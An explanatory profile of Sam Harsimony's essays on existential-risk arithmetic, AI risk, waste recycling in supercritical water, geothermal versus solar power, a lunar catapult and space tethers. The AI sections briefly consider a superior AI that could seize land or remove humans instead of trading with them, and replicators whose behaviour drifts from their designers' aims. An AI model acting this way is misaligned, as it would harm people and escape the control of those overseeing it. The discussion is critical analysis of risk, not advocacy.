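# Sam Harsimony's essays on the long-run future: space industry, the ownership of space, and AI risk

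## Who Sam Harsimony is, and the posts on existential risk and AI

Sam Harsimony writes *Splitting Infinity*, a free newsletter on technology, economics and the long-run future, subtitled "Roadmapping a better future for everything". The newsletter directory Reletter listed 60 issues in June 2026. Since 2021 Harsimony has also posted as harsimony on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who want to do the most good with limited money and time, and on LessWrong, a discussion site where the dangers of advanced AI are a regular topic. Harsimony's older WordPress blog has essays on reducing the need for sleep and on the ethics of immortality.

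Many of the newsletter's essays are about space, including material from the Moon, long rotating cables that fling spacecraft onward, and how to tax what lies beyond Earth. Harsimony wrote most of the AI posts earlier, between 2021 and 2022, and has mostly avoided the subject in the newsletter because "everyone is talking about it".

### Longtermism and existential risk

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, because most lives may be lived then. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* reproduces a calculation by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that connects the two ideas. It assumes that 10¹⁸ years of human life are still to come, even without settling space or running minds as software. At current lifespans, that is about 10¹⁶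 lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then have an expected gain of 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or a hundred million lives.

Harris explains in *Summary* that some people conclude that making extinction very slightly less likely is by far the best use of scarce resources, ahead of fighting poverty or disease. *Summary* covers a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects that conclusion. Harsimony had already addressed part of the same subject in March 2021, with a short model on LessWrong.

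### A formula for the value of reducing risk

The model has four ingredients:

- *p* is the chance of human extinction in any one century.
- γ = 1 − *p* is the chance of surviving that century.
- *V*(*t*) is the value of century *t*, however one chooses to measure value.
- *r* is a "risk reduction coefficient", the factor by which removing some danger raises γ. It runs from 1 (no effect) to 1/γ (certain survival).

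Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives to that century, so the future is worth the sum of γᵗ*V*(*t*) over all centuries. If every century has the same value *V*, the sum is a geometric series equal to *V*/(1 − γ). The intervention changes it to *V*/(1 − *r*γ).

Harsimony's example compares two worlds, one with a 1% risk of extinction per century and one with 2%. In both, nuclear war accounts for half a percentage point, and somebody abolishes nuclear weapons for good. With *V* set to 1, the formula gives:

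| | 1% risk per century | 2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the future with nuclear weapons | 100 | 50 |
| Value of the future without them | 200 | 66.7 |
| Gain | 100 | 16.7 |

The same achievement is worth six times as much in the safer world. (Harsimony's post has 16 where the table has 50. The slip matters, because a rise from 16 to 66.7 would be fourfold, and Harsimony's claim that the safer world gains more in relative terms as well would then be false. With the correct figure the claim holds: one future doubles and the other grows by a third.)

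In general, permanently reducing a risk *p* by *d* gains *Vd*/(*p*(*p* − *d*)). For small *d* that is roughly *Vd*/*p*², so halving the background risk makes the next small cut four times as valuable. Harsimony's resulting strategy was to look for quick, early reductions, since each one raises the value of later ones and might attract more investment. New technology has the opposite effect. If AI raises *p*, it also lowers the value of reducing the risk from asteroids or bombs.

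The formula goes to infinity as survival becomes certain, which could favor betting everything on a long shot. Harsimony was hesitant about such a "hail Mary" because the infinity comes from assuming that the universe lasts forever.

Thorstad's simplest model, from *High risk, low reward*, is almost identical to Harsimony's but gives a much lower value for reducing risk. Risk is again constant per century, and each century is again worth a fixed amount *v*, but the intervention lasts for only one century. (Thorstad's *r* is the risk Harsimony calls *p*, not the coefficient *r*.) Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, and the future after survival is worth *v*/*r*. The intervention is therefore worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

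If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth removes two percentage points of danger but protects a future worth only five centuries. If the risk is 0.2%, the same cut removes a hundredth as much danger but protects a future worth 500 centuries. Either way, the gain is a tenth of one century's value. Even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than *v*, which is a lot by ordinary standards but far below Bostrom's astronomical totals. Across a wider range of assumptions, Thorstad finds that a high estimate of existential risk sharply lowers the value of reducing it.

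The two models differ in how long a success lasts. In Harsimony's model, abolished weapons stay abolished for all time. That is a strong assumption, because people could scrap every warhead in 2030 and build new ones in 2130. Longtermists can respond with what philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. If risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, surviving this century leads to a future worth 1,000 centuries, and the same one-tenth cut gains 20*v* instead of 0.1*v*. Nearly all of the astronomical value comes from that later fall in risk, and neither Harsimony's formula nor Thorstad's gives any reason to expect it.

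### Grey goo, and three paths

Two months before the formula, in *Grey Goo Requires AI* (January 2021), Harsimony had argued that grey goo should not count as a separate existential risk. Grey goo is the scenario in which self-replicating machines turn all the matter on Earth into copies of themselves. The essay begins by listing what a general replicator needs: energy, a means of moving, instruments for identifying nearby elements, tools to dig up and refine them, machinery to make and assemble components, a blueprint to pass on, and a rule for deciding what to do next. Engineers had most of these processes by the middle of the twentieth century.

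Harsimony traces the danger of self-replicating machines to copying errors. He imagines a machine instructed to move one kilometre west, make one copy and repeat. A cosmic ray deletes the "k" in "km", and the mutant's descendants end up a metre apart, a thousand times as dense as planned. Another copy has a faulty compass and leads its line north. Most mutations would simply break the machine, but natural selection would favour the few that helped it multiply, and in biology the same process eventually produced general intelligence. People could scrap the replicators before they became intelligent. After that, humanity would face intelligent machines whose behaviour had drifted from what their designers wanted, which is the alignment problem that AI researchers already study. Harsimony concluded that AI safety deserved the effort and that nanotechnology did not need separate treatment as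 an existential risk, especially as dangerous AI would probably arrive first.

Commenters challenged both ends of this argument. One pointed out that engineers need not copy biology's tolerance for mutation. They can encrypt a machine's instructions so that a single wrong bit scrambles everything, and the damaged machine stops working instead of evolving. That makes accidental goo less likely, so it hardly weakens Harsimony's conclusion.

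The other objection is stronger. A replicator that needs only carbon dioxide and water would not have to think to find them, because both are almost everywhere. Readers suggested a modified bacterium, or an airborne mould that uses up the atmosphere's carbon dioxide until the planet freezes. Another suggestion was artificial ants, built by a malicious designer, that have a poisonous bite, hide in dark corners and copy themselves every hour from wood, plastic or flesh. A computer virus also works without being intelligent, because its author did the thinking in advance.

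Harsimony conceded that nanotechnology is still a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could do huge damage without eliminating humanity, and agreed that shelters and defensive replicators would be sensible. Harsimony still claimed that a replicator would have to outsmart humanity "in some sense" to kill everyone, but this claim is too loose to support the original conclusion. If a simple machine can outsmart humanity through cleverness its designer built into it, then the ants qualify, but alignment research would not stop them, since they are doing exactly what their maker wants. Harsimony proposed handling malicious replicators with whatever plan people have for malicious AI. Somebody would still have to build the defences against goo, and in the commenters' scenarios they would have to build them beforehand.

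In June 2021 Harsimony turned to AI directly with *Three Paths to Existential Risk from AI*. A reader objected that none of the scenarios gave the AI a big advantage in intelligence or in doing many things at once. Harsimony replied that superior intelligence underlay all of them, and granted that an AI might follow all three paths at the same time. Harsimony left open whether defences against combinations would work better than blocking each path separately.

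### Narrow AI as a way to gain time

Harsimony's main practical proposal on AI is in *Satisf-AI* (a play on "satisfy"). Harsimony would rather ask how to get the benefits of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, without building one, whereas safety researchers typically ask how to build a safe one.

People want AI to invent things, do jobs and make decisions. For inventions, Harsimony suggests automating experiments on a massive scale, with simple algorithms choosing the next experiment and human researchers directing the search. Jobs could be redesigned so that simple robots can do them, an approach Harsimony credits to the restaurant Cala. Decisions could be left partly to markets in which people bet on the results of different choices, and partly to rules of thumb that anyone can inspect. If such systems met most of the demand, companies would have less reason to race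 towards dangerous AI, and safety researchers would have more time. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, harsimony recommended steering development towards "narrow and simple AI models" as a complement to safety work.

Harsimony acknowledges that the idea has predecessors. It also faces a well-known objection from the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that AI tools tend to become agents because removing the human from the loop is profitable. Harsimony accepts this, and agrees that decisions are the hardest of the three areas to handle with weak systems, but replies that some level of agency is harmless, since insects have something like it and do not threaten civilisation. Harsimony also argues that making a narrow system more complex is not always worthwhile. Slightly better film recommendations, for example, do not justify vastly more computation. That is fair for films, but in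 finance or military planning a slightly better decision can justify an enormous amount of computation, and competitive pressure is worst in those fields. Harsimony still wants alignment research wherever strong AI is both valuable and hard to replace.

In *Why I'm Optimistic About Near-Term AI Risk* (May 2022), Harsimony was not worried about an existential risk from AI in the next 10 to 20 years. Harsimony predicted that companies would keep improving large general models for a while but eventually run short of data. Even before then, they would turn to smaller, faster versions that specialise in particular tasks and are easier to audit. Industries would adopt these slowly. Harsimony concluded that most of the AI safety field therefore had time to invest in infrastructure and recruitment.

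Harsimony thought that most people in the field would agree. Several of them disagreed in the comments, and one put existential risk within about a decade at 50% or more. Others found the optimistic scenario plausible but said it had to hold for every laboratory, because a single incautious group that built a dangerous system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Several laboratories were also openly trying to build general AI, however profitable narrow AI might be. Harsimony mostly agreed that people would push past what was useful, and said the disagreement was about timing.

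The forecast has years left to run, but the critics were closer about the direction of the industry. As of December 2026, the leading models are general systems that work as agents, alone or in large teams, and the specialised models Harsimony expected have not displaced them.

Harsimony was optimistic about timing but still took alignment work seriously. In another forum comment, Harsimony observed that pessimists think nothing will help and optimists think AI will be aligned by default, so both have a reason not to work on alignment. Harsimony advised assuming that the work does reduce risk, because doing too much of it is far less harmful than doing too little.

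### Data as the bottleneck

Harsimony returned to AI in early 2025 with *On AI Scaling*, in the newsletter. The starting point is a scaling law, an equation that predicts how well a language model performs from the resources that went into training it. In outline:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and *D* the amount of training data. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. Bigger models and more data shrink the last two terms, with diminishing returns. *E* never shrinks. It is the unpredictability of the data itself, about 1.82 per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. (Harsimony tentatively reads this as 1.82 bits. Researchers normally state this loss in natural-logarithm units, which would make it about 2.6 bits. The argument does not depend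 on it.)

From this, Harsimony argues that dataset size and quality are "the only bottleneck". A model that learns from the moves of chess players rated 2000 will approach a rating of 2000 and settle there. Adding moves by players rated 1000 will make it settle somewhere between the two ratings. Training a model on its own unfiltered output cannot lead to endless self-improvement, because that output adds no new information.

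The supply of good text is also finite. Harsimony estimates that the Library of Congress holds at most 10 trillion words and that a century of research papers holds 4 trillion. Together that is about 18 trillion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion Meta used for Llama 3. The figure for papers is probably too high, since it applies today's rate of publication to the whole century.

The exception, a very large one, is any domain where a computer can check the answer. A program can play chess against itself, run its own code or verify its own proofs, and so produce as much reliable data as needed. Harsimony says this should be enough "to do just about anything", although checking is difficult in much of life and returns diminish here too. Harsimony keeps the general claim by counting human ratings, filtering decisions and the verdicts of proof checkers as data, a definition so broad that it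 is hard to see what could refute the claim. A laboratory that makes its own data needs computers and good methods, the inputs that the word "only" was supposed to rule out.

A later newsletter post, *Economic futures for LLM inference*, is about the business of running models. The difficulties Harsimony lists include a chip supply chain made up of monopolists, each of whom can add a markup.

### Would an AI rather trade?

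In a LessWrong comment on someone else's model of AI risk, Harsimony suggested that the model include what humans can produce. People might have a comparative advantage in some goods, in which case an AI might get more of what it wants by leaving them alive, or even by making them more productive.

Comparative advantage depends on what each side gives up to make something. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or 100 loaves of bread, and a person can make one chip or two loaves. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one chip for each loaf it makes, while the person gives up only half a chip. If the AI gives the person three quarters of a chip for each loaf, both gain.

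The reply is that gains from trade do not guarantee humans enough to live on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made this argument in a 2024 essay on why superintelligences would not spare Earth a little sunlight, and the researcher Steven Byrnes took up the same theme in 2025 in *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re: future AI*. In the bread example, the AI will never pay more than one chip for a loaf, so an hour of human work earns at most two chips, which the AI can make in 72 seconds. If the AI could make three chips with the land and energy that keep a person alive for that hour, it can outbid the person for that land and energy.

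The theory also compares trading with not trading, on the assumption that both sides keep their property. An AI strong enough to take the land has a third option. For Harsimony's suggestion to work, trade with humans has to be worth more to the AI than what it would gain by removing them, minus what it would lose in the fight. Harsimony said only that this "may" be so, and offered it as an extension to a model. The suggestion identifies what such a model should estimate, but it is weak grounds for reassurance, because as the AI becomes more capable, human labour adds less and the AI would lose less in a fight.

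### Regulation

In November 2022 Harsimony compared regulation, new technology and the culture of the research community as ways to slow the scaling of AI systems, and favored culture. Researchers can refuse to collaborate with a reckless group, warn newcomers against joining it and stop sharing know-how, all faster than a legislature can pass a bill. Rules are easy to get around. If a law capped the number of parameters, developers could recover some of the performance by storing each parameter at higher precision. Established companies might also lobby for safety rules to keep out new competitors. Harsimony admitted that disapproval cannot stop a group completely independent of the community. This is a serious gap, because a company with enough money can hire its own researchers and keep its know-how to itself.

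On Bluesky, around October 2025, Harsimony expressed a similar view, that AI safety matters in the long term but early regulation is suspect. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the federal government was meanwhile relying on voluntary commitments, under which six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

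## Cheap energy and materials, on Earth and from the Moon

In essays on energy and materials, Harsimony usually starts with a physical process that already works somewhere and asks what would become cheap if people used it on a large scale. The answer is carbon in one essay and rock in orbit in another.

### Recycling waste in supercritical water

Above 374°C and about 218 atmospheres, water becomes supercritical, meaning the difference between liquid and gas disappears. Oils and oxygen both dissolve in it, so they mix completely and react fast. In *Recycling Atoms With Supercritical Water*, Harsimony proposes feeding sewage, paper, plastic, garden waste and food into such a reactor. The waste would burn to simple molecules such as carbon dioxide, water and nitrogen, and give off useful heat.

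The essay says this takes only water, but operators also have to pump in air or oxygen. The claim that the process destroys almost anything organic is well supported. *Researchers Destroy “Forever Chemicals” Using Supercritical Water*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, describes a reactor that turns these very stable pollutants into harmless by-products.

Harsimony's larger aim is to prevent a shortage of carbon. Air is only about 0.04% carbon dioxide. The essay quotes Austin Vernon and Eli Dourado, two writers on energy technology, who expect manufacturers to make plastics from carbon dioxide in the air once energy is cheap enough. Each tonne of polyethylene would then lock up more than three tonnes of the gas. The chemistry is right (the figure is about 3.1), but the shortage is a long way off. Making all of the world's plastic from air, roughly 400 million tonnes a year,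 would remove about 1.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide annually, while burning fossil fuels adds nearly 40 billion.

The reactor would be useful well before any shortage, because its exhaust is concentrated carbon dioxide, which is much easier to collect than the trace in the air. Harsimony suggests stopping the burn early to get carbon monoxide, which chemists can use in more reactions than carbon dioxide. Turning either gas back into plastic takes more energy than the burning released, so reusing the carbon is cheap only if energy is cheap.

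Harsimony imagines local plants that turn sewage into clean water, hydrogen and fuel, with workshops next door making plastics, fertiliser and medicines. The main obstacle Harsimony names is corrosion, and another is salt. Salt barely dissolves in supercritical water, which Harsimony counts as an advantage for desalination, but this also means it settles inside reactors and clogs them.

Living things already do a lot of complicated chemistry at ordinary temperatures. Reletter lists a 2026 essay by Harsimony about this kind of production, *From growing things to making things*, subtitled "Biology makes the impossible possible, at a cost".

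### Solar against geothermal

The recycling essay proposes using geothermal heat from Quaise, a company that wants to drill many kilometres down by vaporising granite with a beam similar to microwaves. At those depths, rock almost anywhere on Earth is hot enough to make water supercritical.

The blogger bhauth (2024), in *microwave drilling startups*, argued that the plan is impractical. Vaporised rock condenses on the pipe and the walls of the hole. Blowing the rock out takes air compressed to about 20 atmospheres for a hole one kilometre deep, and far more for deeper holes. The pipe that carries the beam loses about a fifth of the power in every kilometre, so only about a tenth is left after ten kilometres. Hot rock under pressure also creeps inward and closes the hole.

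bhauth estimated that a well would take significantly more than ten years to repay the energy spent on drilling it. This depends much more on how much heat the well yields than on the drilling. A hole 20 cm wide and 10 km deep contains about 310 cubic metres of rock. bhauth allows 7 MWh per cubic metre for vaporising the rock and 5 MWh for the air. With losses in the pipe, the total is about 10,000 MWh. A well that produced 1 MW of electricity would repay that in 14 months, and one that produced 100 kW would need more than 11 years. bhauth assumed a single hole, which draws its heat slowly through the surrounding rock. A commenter objected that most geothermal plants use more efficient layouts, but bhauth doubted that fracturing the rock between two holes would work at such temperatures and pressures.

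In reply to bhauth's post, Harsimony suggested that the rock dust might be useful, since mines use a lot of energy crushing ore. The energy saving is unlikely to matter, because vaporising rock takes about 2,600 kWh per tonne, while crushing and grinding usually take a few tens of kWh.

In the same comment, Harsimony mentioned always having doubted that enhanced geothermal power, which involves fracturing hot rock and pumping water through the cracks, would beat solar on cost. The recycling idea doesn't depend on geothermal power, because any strong heat source can make water supercritical. Some coal plants already do this, and the burning waste would supply much of the heat.

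Recent work on geothermal power is mostly consistent with Harsimony's view of the price of raw energy. In *Updating on Geothermal's 2025 Progress (in 2026)*, Vernon (2026) reports that Fervo, which fractures rock between two horizontal wells, and most of its competitors have become much faster at drilling. Vernon expects these gains to level off because lining the hole and pumping cement are already close to their physical limits, even though drills can cut rock faster.

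Geothermal power has a better chance with customers who need electricity all night. *Advanced Geothermal Energy*, a May 2026 report from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends it for data centres and factories for this reason. Columbia Business School researchers think it could match the cost of solar and wind with storage by 2035, but Harsimony is more interested in doing without storage.

A reader who works in solar project finance challenged Harsimony on this during a discussion of the ideas of Casey Handmer, an engineer who wants to make fuel from sunlight and air. The reader had recently seen panels quoted at $0.30 per watt and put the full cost of a large American solar farm at $1.10 to $1.20 per watt. Harsimony accepted that grid-connected farms would not get dramatically cheaper, since permits, batteries and grid equipment keep the cost up. A methanol factory could avoid most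 of those costs by having its own panels and running only while the sun shines. Harsimony asked whether such a site could get electricity for about $10 per MWh.

Solar power could sell for one cent per kWh, but only if the whole installation became very cheap. In a sunny place, one watt of panel produces about 2.2 kWh a year, worth 2.2 cents at that price. Over 35 years, at a 7% annual cost of capital, that income justifies spending about 28 cents per watt on everything, including land and labour. The reader's figure of $0.30 per watt for panels alone is already higher than that. Harsimony had heard a rumour of panels at $0.07 per watt in Germany, which would leave 21 cents for the rest. The reader added that some developers signed contracts for power at under $20 per MWh between 2019 and 2021. The reader thought those projects probably needed optimistic assumptions about income after the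 contracts ended.

### A catapult on the Moon

Rockets are about 90% propellant by mass, because lifting anything off Earth takes so much energy. The Moon's gravity is much weaker, so Harsimony asks whether it would be cheaper to bring building material from there to low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, where most spacecraft first arrive.

Rocket fuel is hard to get on the Moon, so Harsimony wants an electric launcher. Earlier proposals used a mass driver, a long rail that accelerates its cargo with magnets. Harsimony prefers a compact catapult like the one the company SpinLaunch is developing, which spins a projectile on a rotating arm and releases it. On Earth the arm needs a vacuum chamber, and the projectile slams into the air when it leaves. The Moon has almost no air, so a catapult there would avoid both problems.

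The estimate assumes that SpaceX's Starship can carry cargo to low Earth orbit for $100/kg. (Launches today typically cost thousands of dollars per kilogram.) It then goes as follows:

- A 100-tonne catapult fits on one Starship. Getting that ship to the Moon takes about 10 flights, most of them to refuel it in orbit, and costs $100 million.
- The catapult makes 10,000 throws of 10 tonnes each. Spread over those 100,000 tonnes, its delivery costs $1/kg.
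- Two more Starships bring 1,000 small nuclear reactors, enough for about three throws a day over ten years. The total is now $3/kg.
- Harsimony rounds this up to $10/kg to cover thrusters, mining equipment and robots for assembly and repair.

Lunar rock would therefore cost a tenth as much as material launched from Earth. Harsimony would use it to make heavy, simple things in orbit, such as metal structures, radiators and solar panels. Computer chips would still come from Earth. They are worth thousands of dollars per kilogram, so $100 per kilogram for transport hardly matters, and making them needs a supply chain that nobody could soon copy on the Moon.

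Bulk cargo also suits the catapult. If the arm is 50 metres long, a load moving at the Moon's escape velocity of 2.4 km/s undergoes an acceleration of about 12,000 times Earth's gravity. That does not damage a sack of regolith, the loose rock and dust that covers the Moon.

### Testing the estimate

Harsimony's estimate that a throw uses about 10 MWh is roughly right, partly because two errors happen to offset each other. The essay gives the flying load 5 MWh of kinetic energy, but at escape velocity it would have about 8 MWh. The essay also assumes that each spin-up takes 100 MWh, the figure for SpinLaunch's own system, and that 5% of this, or 5 MWh, is lost. A 100-tonne arm at that speed stores less than 30 MWh, so the same loss rate would waste only about 1.5 MWh. The corrected total is about 9.5 MWh.

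The power supply is harder to defend. The reactors are copies of KRUSTY, a prototype that NASA's Kilopower project tested in Nevada in 2018. Harsimony assumes that each weighs 100 kg and produces about a kilowatt. In NASA's designs, a complete one-kilowatt unit weighs about 400 kg, which would raise the cost of delivering the reactors from $2 to $4 per kilogram of cargo. NASA's ten-kilowatt design would solve the weight problem. Each unit weighs about 1,500 kg, so a hundred would weigh 150 tonnes and fit on Harsimony's two Starships.

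Fuel is a problem too. Each small reactor contains about 28 kg of highly enriched uranium, so a thousand would need 28 tonnes, enough for roughly a thousand nuclear weapons. The larger version would cut this to four to five tonnes, which is still a lot to launch on rockets.

The essay says that lunar electricity would cost $1/kWh, compared with nearly $0.01 on Earth. But its own figures give $2/kWh, because delivering the reactors would cost $200 million and they would supply about 100 million kWh. The $1 figure would be right if a single Starship carried all the reactors. Neither lunar figure includes the price of the reactors.

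That omission affects the whole estimate, which covers the cost of delivering the equipment but largely leaves out the cost of buying it. Every $100 million spent on hardware adds $1/kg. The thousand reactors alone would add $10/kg at $1 million each, which would be cheap for a nuclear reactor.

Harsimony argues that every cost in the plan depends on the price of a Starship launch, so lunar material should stay ten times cheaper however far that price falls. The price of a reactor does not fall when rockets get cheaper:

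| Cost per kg in low Earth orbit | Launch at $1,000/kg | Launch at $100/kg | Launch at $10/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched from Earth | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| From the Moon, Harsimony's estimate | $100 | $10 | $1 |
| From the Moon, with reactors at $1 million each | $110 | $20 | $11 |

With the reactors included, the Moon is five times cheaper at launch costs of $100/kg and slightly more expensive at $10/kg. Cheap rockets make lunar industry easier to build but also reduce the need for its products.

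Solar panels would remove much of this problem. The lunar night lasts two weeks, but a catapult can shut down until morning, like the methanol factory. About 2.3 MW of panels would provide enough energy over ten years of lunar days. At 100 watts per kilogram, they would weigh 23 tonnes and cost $23 million to deliver. Even at $10 per watt, buying and delivering them would add less than 50 cents per kilogram of cargo. Harsimony mentions that the spinning arm could store energy and smooth out an unsteady supply. In a later comment, Harsimony proposed running two catapults side by side, with the first passing its remaining energy to the second after throwing its load, which allows more frequent launches.

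The thrusters are a bigger weakness. A load that leaves the Moon at about escape velocity reaches Earth at around 11 km/s, some 3 km/s too fast for low orbit. It has to be steered and slowed down by an engine, a heat shield for a pass through the upper atmosphere, or a rotating cable that catches it. Harsimony puts the cost of getting equipment from Earth to the Moon at $1,000/kg, so if each 10-tonne load needs just 100 kg of it, each throw costs another $100,000, or $10/kg. Crews in orbit could collect the equipment and send it back, but the return trip costs money too. Future engineers might be able to make heat shields out of regolith, which would help a lot. The guidance system would still have to survive the throw, but the electronics in guided artillery shells already survive being fired.

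Finally, the essay compares raw lunar rock with finished goods from Earth. A steel beam from Earth is ready to use on arrival, while regolith needs a factory in orbit to turn it into metal, and somebody has to launch and run that factory. Lunar material at $20 or $30/kg could still be cheaper than goods from Earth at $100/kg, but the margin is much smaller than the essay suggests.

### Oxygen first

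Liquid oxygen is the near-term product that excites Harsimony most. Rockets carry both fuel and the oxygen to burn it, and the oxygen is much heavier. Harsimony puts oxygen at 70% of a fully fuelled Starship by mass in the essay and 80% in a later comment. The lower figure is closer, though oxygen is nearly 80% of the propellant alone. If a ship bound for the Moon could get its oxygen in orbit, tankers from Earth would need to bring only methane, which would take about 2 refuelling flights instead of 10.

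Regolith is about 45% oxygen by mass, but the oxygen is bound in minerals, and extracting a kilogram takes about 10 kWh even in an efficient plant. That would add $10 to $20/kg at Harsimony's lunar electricity prices, so it makes more sense to throw raw regolith and extract the oxygen in orbit, where solar panels are much cheaper to deliver. Filling one Starship takes about 940 tonnes of oxygen, or 2,100 tonnes of regolith, which the catapult could launch in 210 throws over two to three months. At $20/kg, the regolith would cost $42 million before extraction, compared with $94 million to launch the oxygen from Earth.

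Oxygen is a good first product because its buyers would already be in orbit and the metal left over is useful. Cheaper refuelling would also lower the cost of sending more equipment to the Moon. Harsimony expects government missions to start this self-reinforcing loop, but thinks the technology is decades away.

### Who would buy it

The catapult would deliver 10,000 tonnes a year, more than 20 times the mass of the International Space Station. Supplying oxygen for a few Starships would use only part of that.

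Computing in orbit might create demand for lunar material. In a February 2026 post, *I guess we're doing Moon factories now*, Handmer connected lunar manufacturing with AI data centres in space. The idea fits Harsimony's division of labour, since much of an orbital data centre's weight would be in its solar panels and radiators. At 100 watts per kilogram, a one-gigawatt centre would weigh 10,000 tonnes, equal to a year of the catapult's output.

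Even so, its owner would have little reason to buy from the Moon. Launching all of it from Earth at $100/kg would cost $1 billion, and the chips would cost tens of billions. Using lunar parts to avoid most of the launch bill would cut the total by a few per cent, but the owner would have to depend on an untried lunar factory. Lunar parts would be more attractive if companies wanted so many data centres that Earth's rockets could not keep up.

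The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, expects the Moon to generate little private revenue soon. This fits Harsimony's timetable, but it means governments would have to pay for the early stages without much help from customers.

The physicist Tom Murphy argued in November 2025 that human futures in space are a fantasy. That criticism applies less to Harsimony's catapult than to a lunar city, because nobody has to live beside the catapult. But it needs machines that can dig abrasive dust, load the arm several times a day and repair one another for ten years. Harsimony accounts for these machines when rounding the $3 figure up to $10.

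## Space tethers and the cost of travel beyond Earth orbit

A space tether is a long cable that rotates in orbit, catches a spacecraft and releases it at a higher speed. It is shorter than a space elevator, a cable that would hang down to the ground and would need materials that nobody can yet make at that length. In Splitting Infinity's *The economics of space tethers*, Harsimony estimates how much fuel a tether would save and how much it would take to put the tether in orbit.

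### Why fuel needs grow so fast

Engineers measure how hard a trip is by its delta-v, the total change in speed the spacecraft needs. A satellite in low Earth orbit moves at just under 8 km/s, but air resistance and gravity raise the delta-v needed to get there to more than 9 km/s. Going from low orbit to the Moon's surface takes another 5.66 km/s.

A rocket speeds up by throwing burnt fuel backwards. Early in the burn, much of what it accelerates is fuel for later, so every extra kilometre per second requires more fuel to carry the fuel. The rocket equation gives the total:

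fuel = *m* × (exp(Δ*v*/*u*) − 1)

Here *m* is the mass of the ship and cargo that arrive, Δ*v* is the delta-v, *u* is the speed of the exhaust, and exp(*y*) is 2.718 to the power *y*. "Fuel" includes the oxygen that burns with it. For Starship, Harsimony uses 200 tonnes for *m* and about 3.73 km/s for *u*. A delta-v of 4 km/s then takes 385 tonnes of fuel, 8 km/s takes 1,510 tonnes and 12 km/s takes 4,800 tonnes. An outside push that cuts the required delta-v by a few kilometres per second therefore saves a lot of fuel.

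### How a tether throws a spacecraft

The middle of the tether, its hub, follows an orbit while the cable rotates around it. The tip moves backwards relative to the hub at the bottom of each rotation and forwards at the top. If the tip moves at speed *V* relative to the hub, a ship that hooks on at the bottom and lets go at the top leaves 2*V* faster than it arrived.

ToughSF's *Space Tethers* (2020), a blog post that Harsimony recommends, describes a tether whose hub moves at 7.3 km/s and whose tip rotates around it at 1.5 km/s. A rocket catches the tip at the bottom of its rotation at 5.8 km/s, rides it for 35 minutes and leaves at the top at 8.8 km/s. A ship that needs less speed can climb along the cable and get off at the hub.

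A faster tip puts more strain on the cable, and every part of the cable also has to hold the part beyond it. The useful tip speed depends on the material's characteristic velocity, *c* = √(2*T*/ρ), where *T* is its tensile strength (the pull it can take per unit of area) and ρ is its density. This velocity is about 0.7 km/s for steel, about 2 km/s for glass fibre and 2.97 km/s for the best carbon fibre.

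The following formula is a reconstruction that reproduces Harsimony's figures:

tether mass ÷ payload mass = *s* × √π × *x* × exp(*x*²), with *x* = *V*/*c*

The safety factor *s* makes the cable stronger than the load requires. Because of the exponential, the mass rises steeply once the tip moves much faster than *c*. ToughSF calculates that, without a safety factor, a steel tether with a tip speed of 1.5 km/s would weigh 212 times as much as its payload, while one made from a slightly older carbon fibre would weigh 1.3 times as much.

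### The Moon and Mars examples

A slow tether saves little fuel, but a fast one is so heavy that launching it uses up the savings. Harsimony looks for the speed with the lowest total. In the same reconstruction, the fuel for each trip is what the ship burns itself, plus the fuel spent launching the tether divided by the number of boosts it performs before wearing out:

fuel per trip = *m* × (exp((Δ*v* − 2*V*)/*u*) − 1) + (*M*/*N*) × (exp(*v*₀/*u*) − 1)

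*M* is the tether's mass, *N* is the number of boosts, and *v*₀ is the delta-v needed to reach the tether's orbit. Harsimony's results imply that *v*₀ is 9 km/s.

For the Moon, Harsimony assumes a ship already in low orbit and a glass tether with a safety factor of 2 that lasts for 100 boosts. The best tip speed is 1.74 km/s, and the tether weighs about 1,310 tonnes. It boosts the ship by 3.48 km/s, so the ship must provide only the other 2.18 km/s, which takes about 159 tonnes of fuel. Launching the tether adds 134 tonnes per trip, for a total of 293 tonnes, compared with 713 without a tether. For Mars, with a delta-v of 9.31 km/s, a 2,560-tonne tether reduces the fuel from 2,230 tonnes to 813.

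A ship in low orbit is already moving at orbital speed, so the hub has to be moving even faster as it passes for the lower tip to match the ship's speed. The tether therefore needs an elongated orbit. Harsimony mentions that tethers sometimes need odd orbits, but the formula has no term for the extra fuel.

### Longer life or stronger material

Harsimony's main conclusion is that people should design tethers to last, and worry less about exotic materials. The formula supports this for the trip to the Moon:

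| Tether | Best tip speed | Tether mass | Fuel per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 713 t |
| Glass, 100 boosts | 1.7 km/s | 1,300 t | 293 t |
| Best carbon fibre, 100 boosts | 2.5 km/s | 1,300 t | 162 t |
| Glass, 1,000 boosts | 2.7 km/s | 6,200 t | 75 t |

A much stronger material would do better, but Harsimony doubts that anyone can make one in bulk. Graphene has a characteristic velocity of 11.4 km/s on paper, but that figure comes from tiny, nearly perfect samples, and large pieces of a material are usually 10 to 100 times weaker than a perfect crystal. Builders could get the same speed by putting three or four ordinary tethers in separate orbits and passing the ship from one to the next. Cooling might also make glass fibre as good as today's carbon fibre. Harsimony would therefore choose a material that crews can easily make, inspect and repair in orbit, perhaps glass from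 the Moon.

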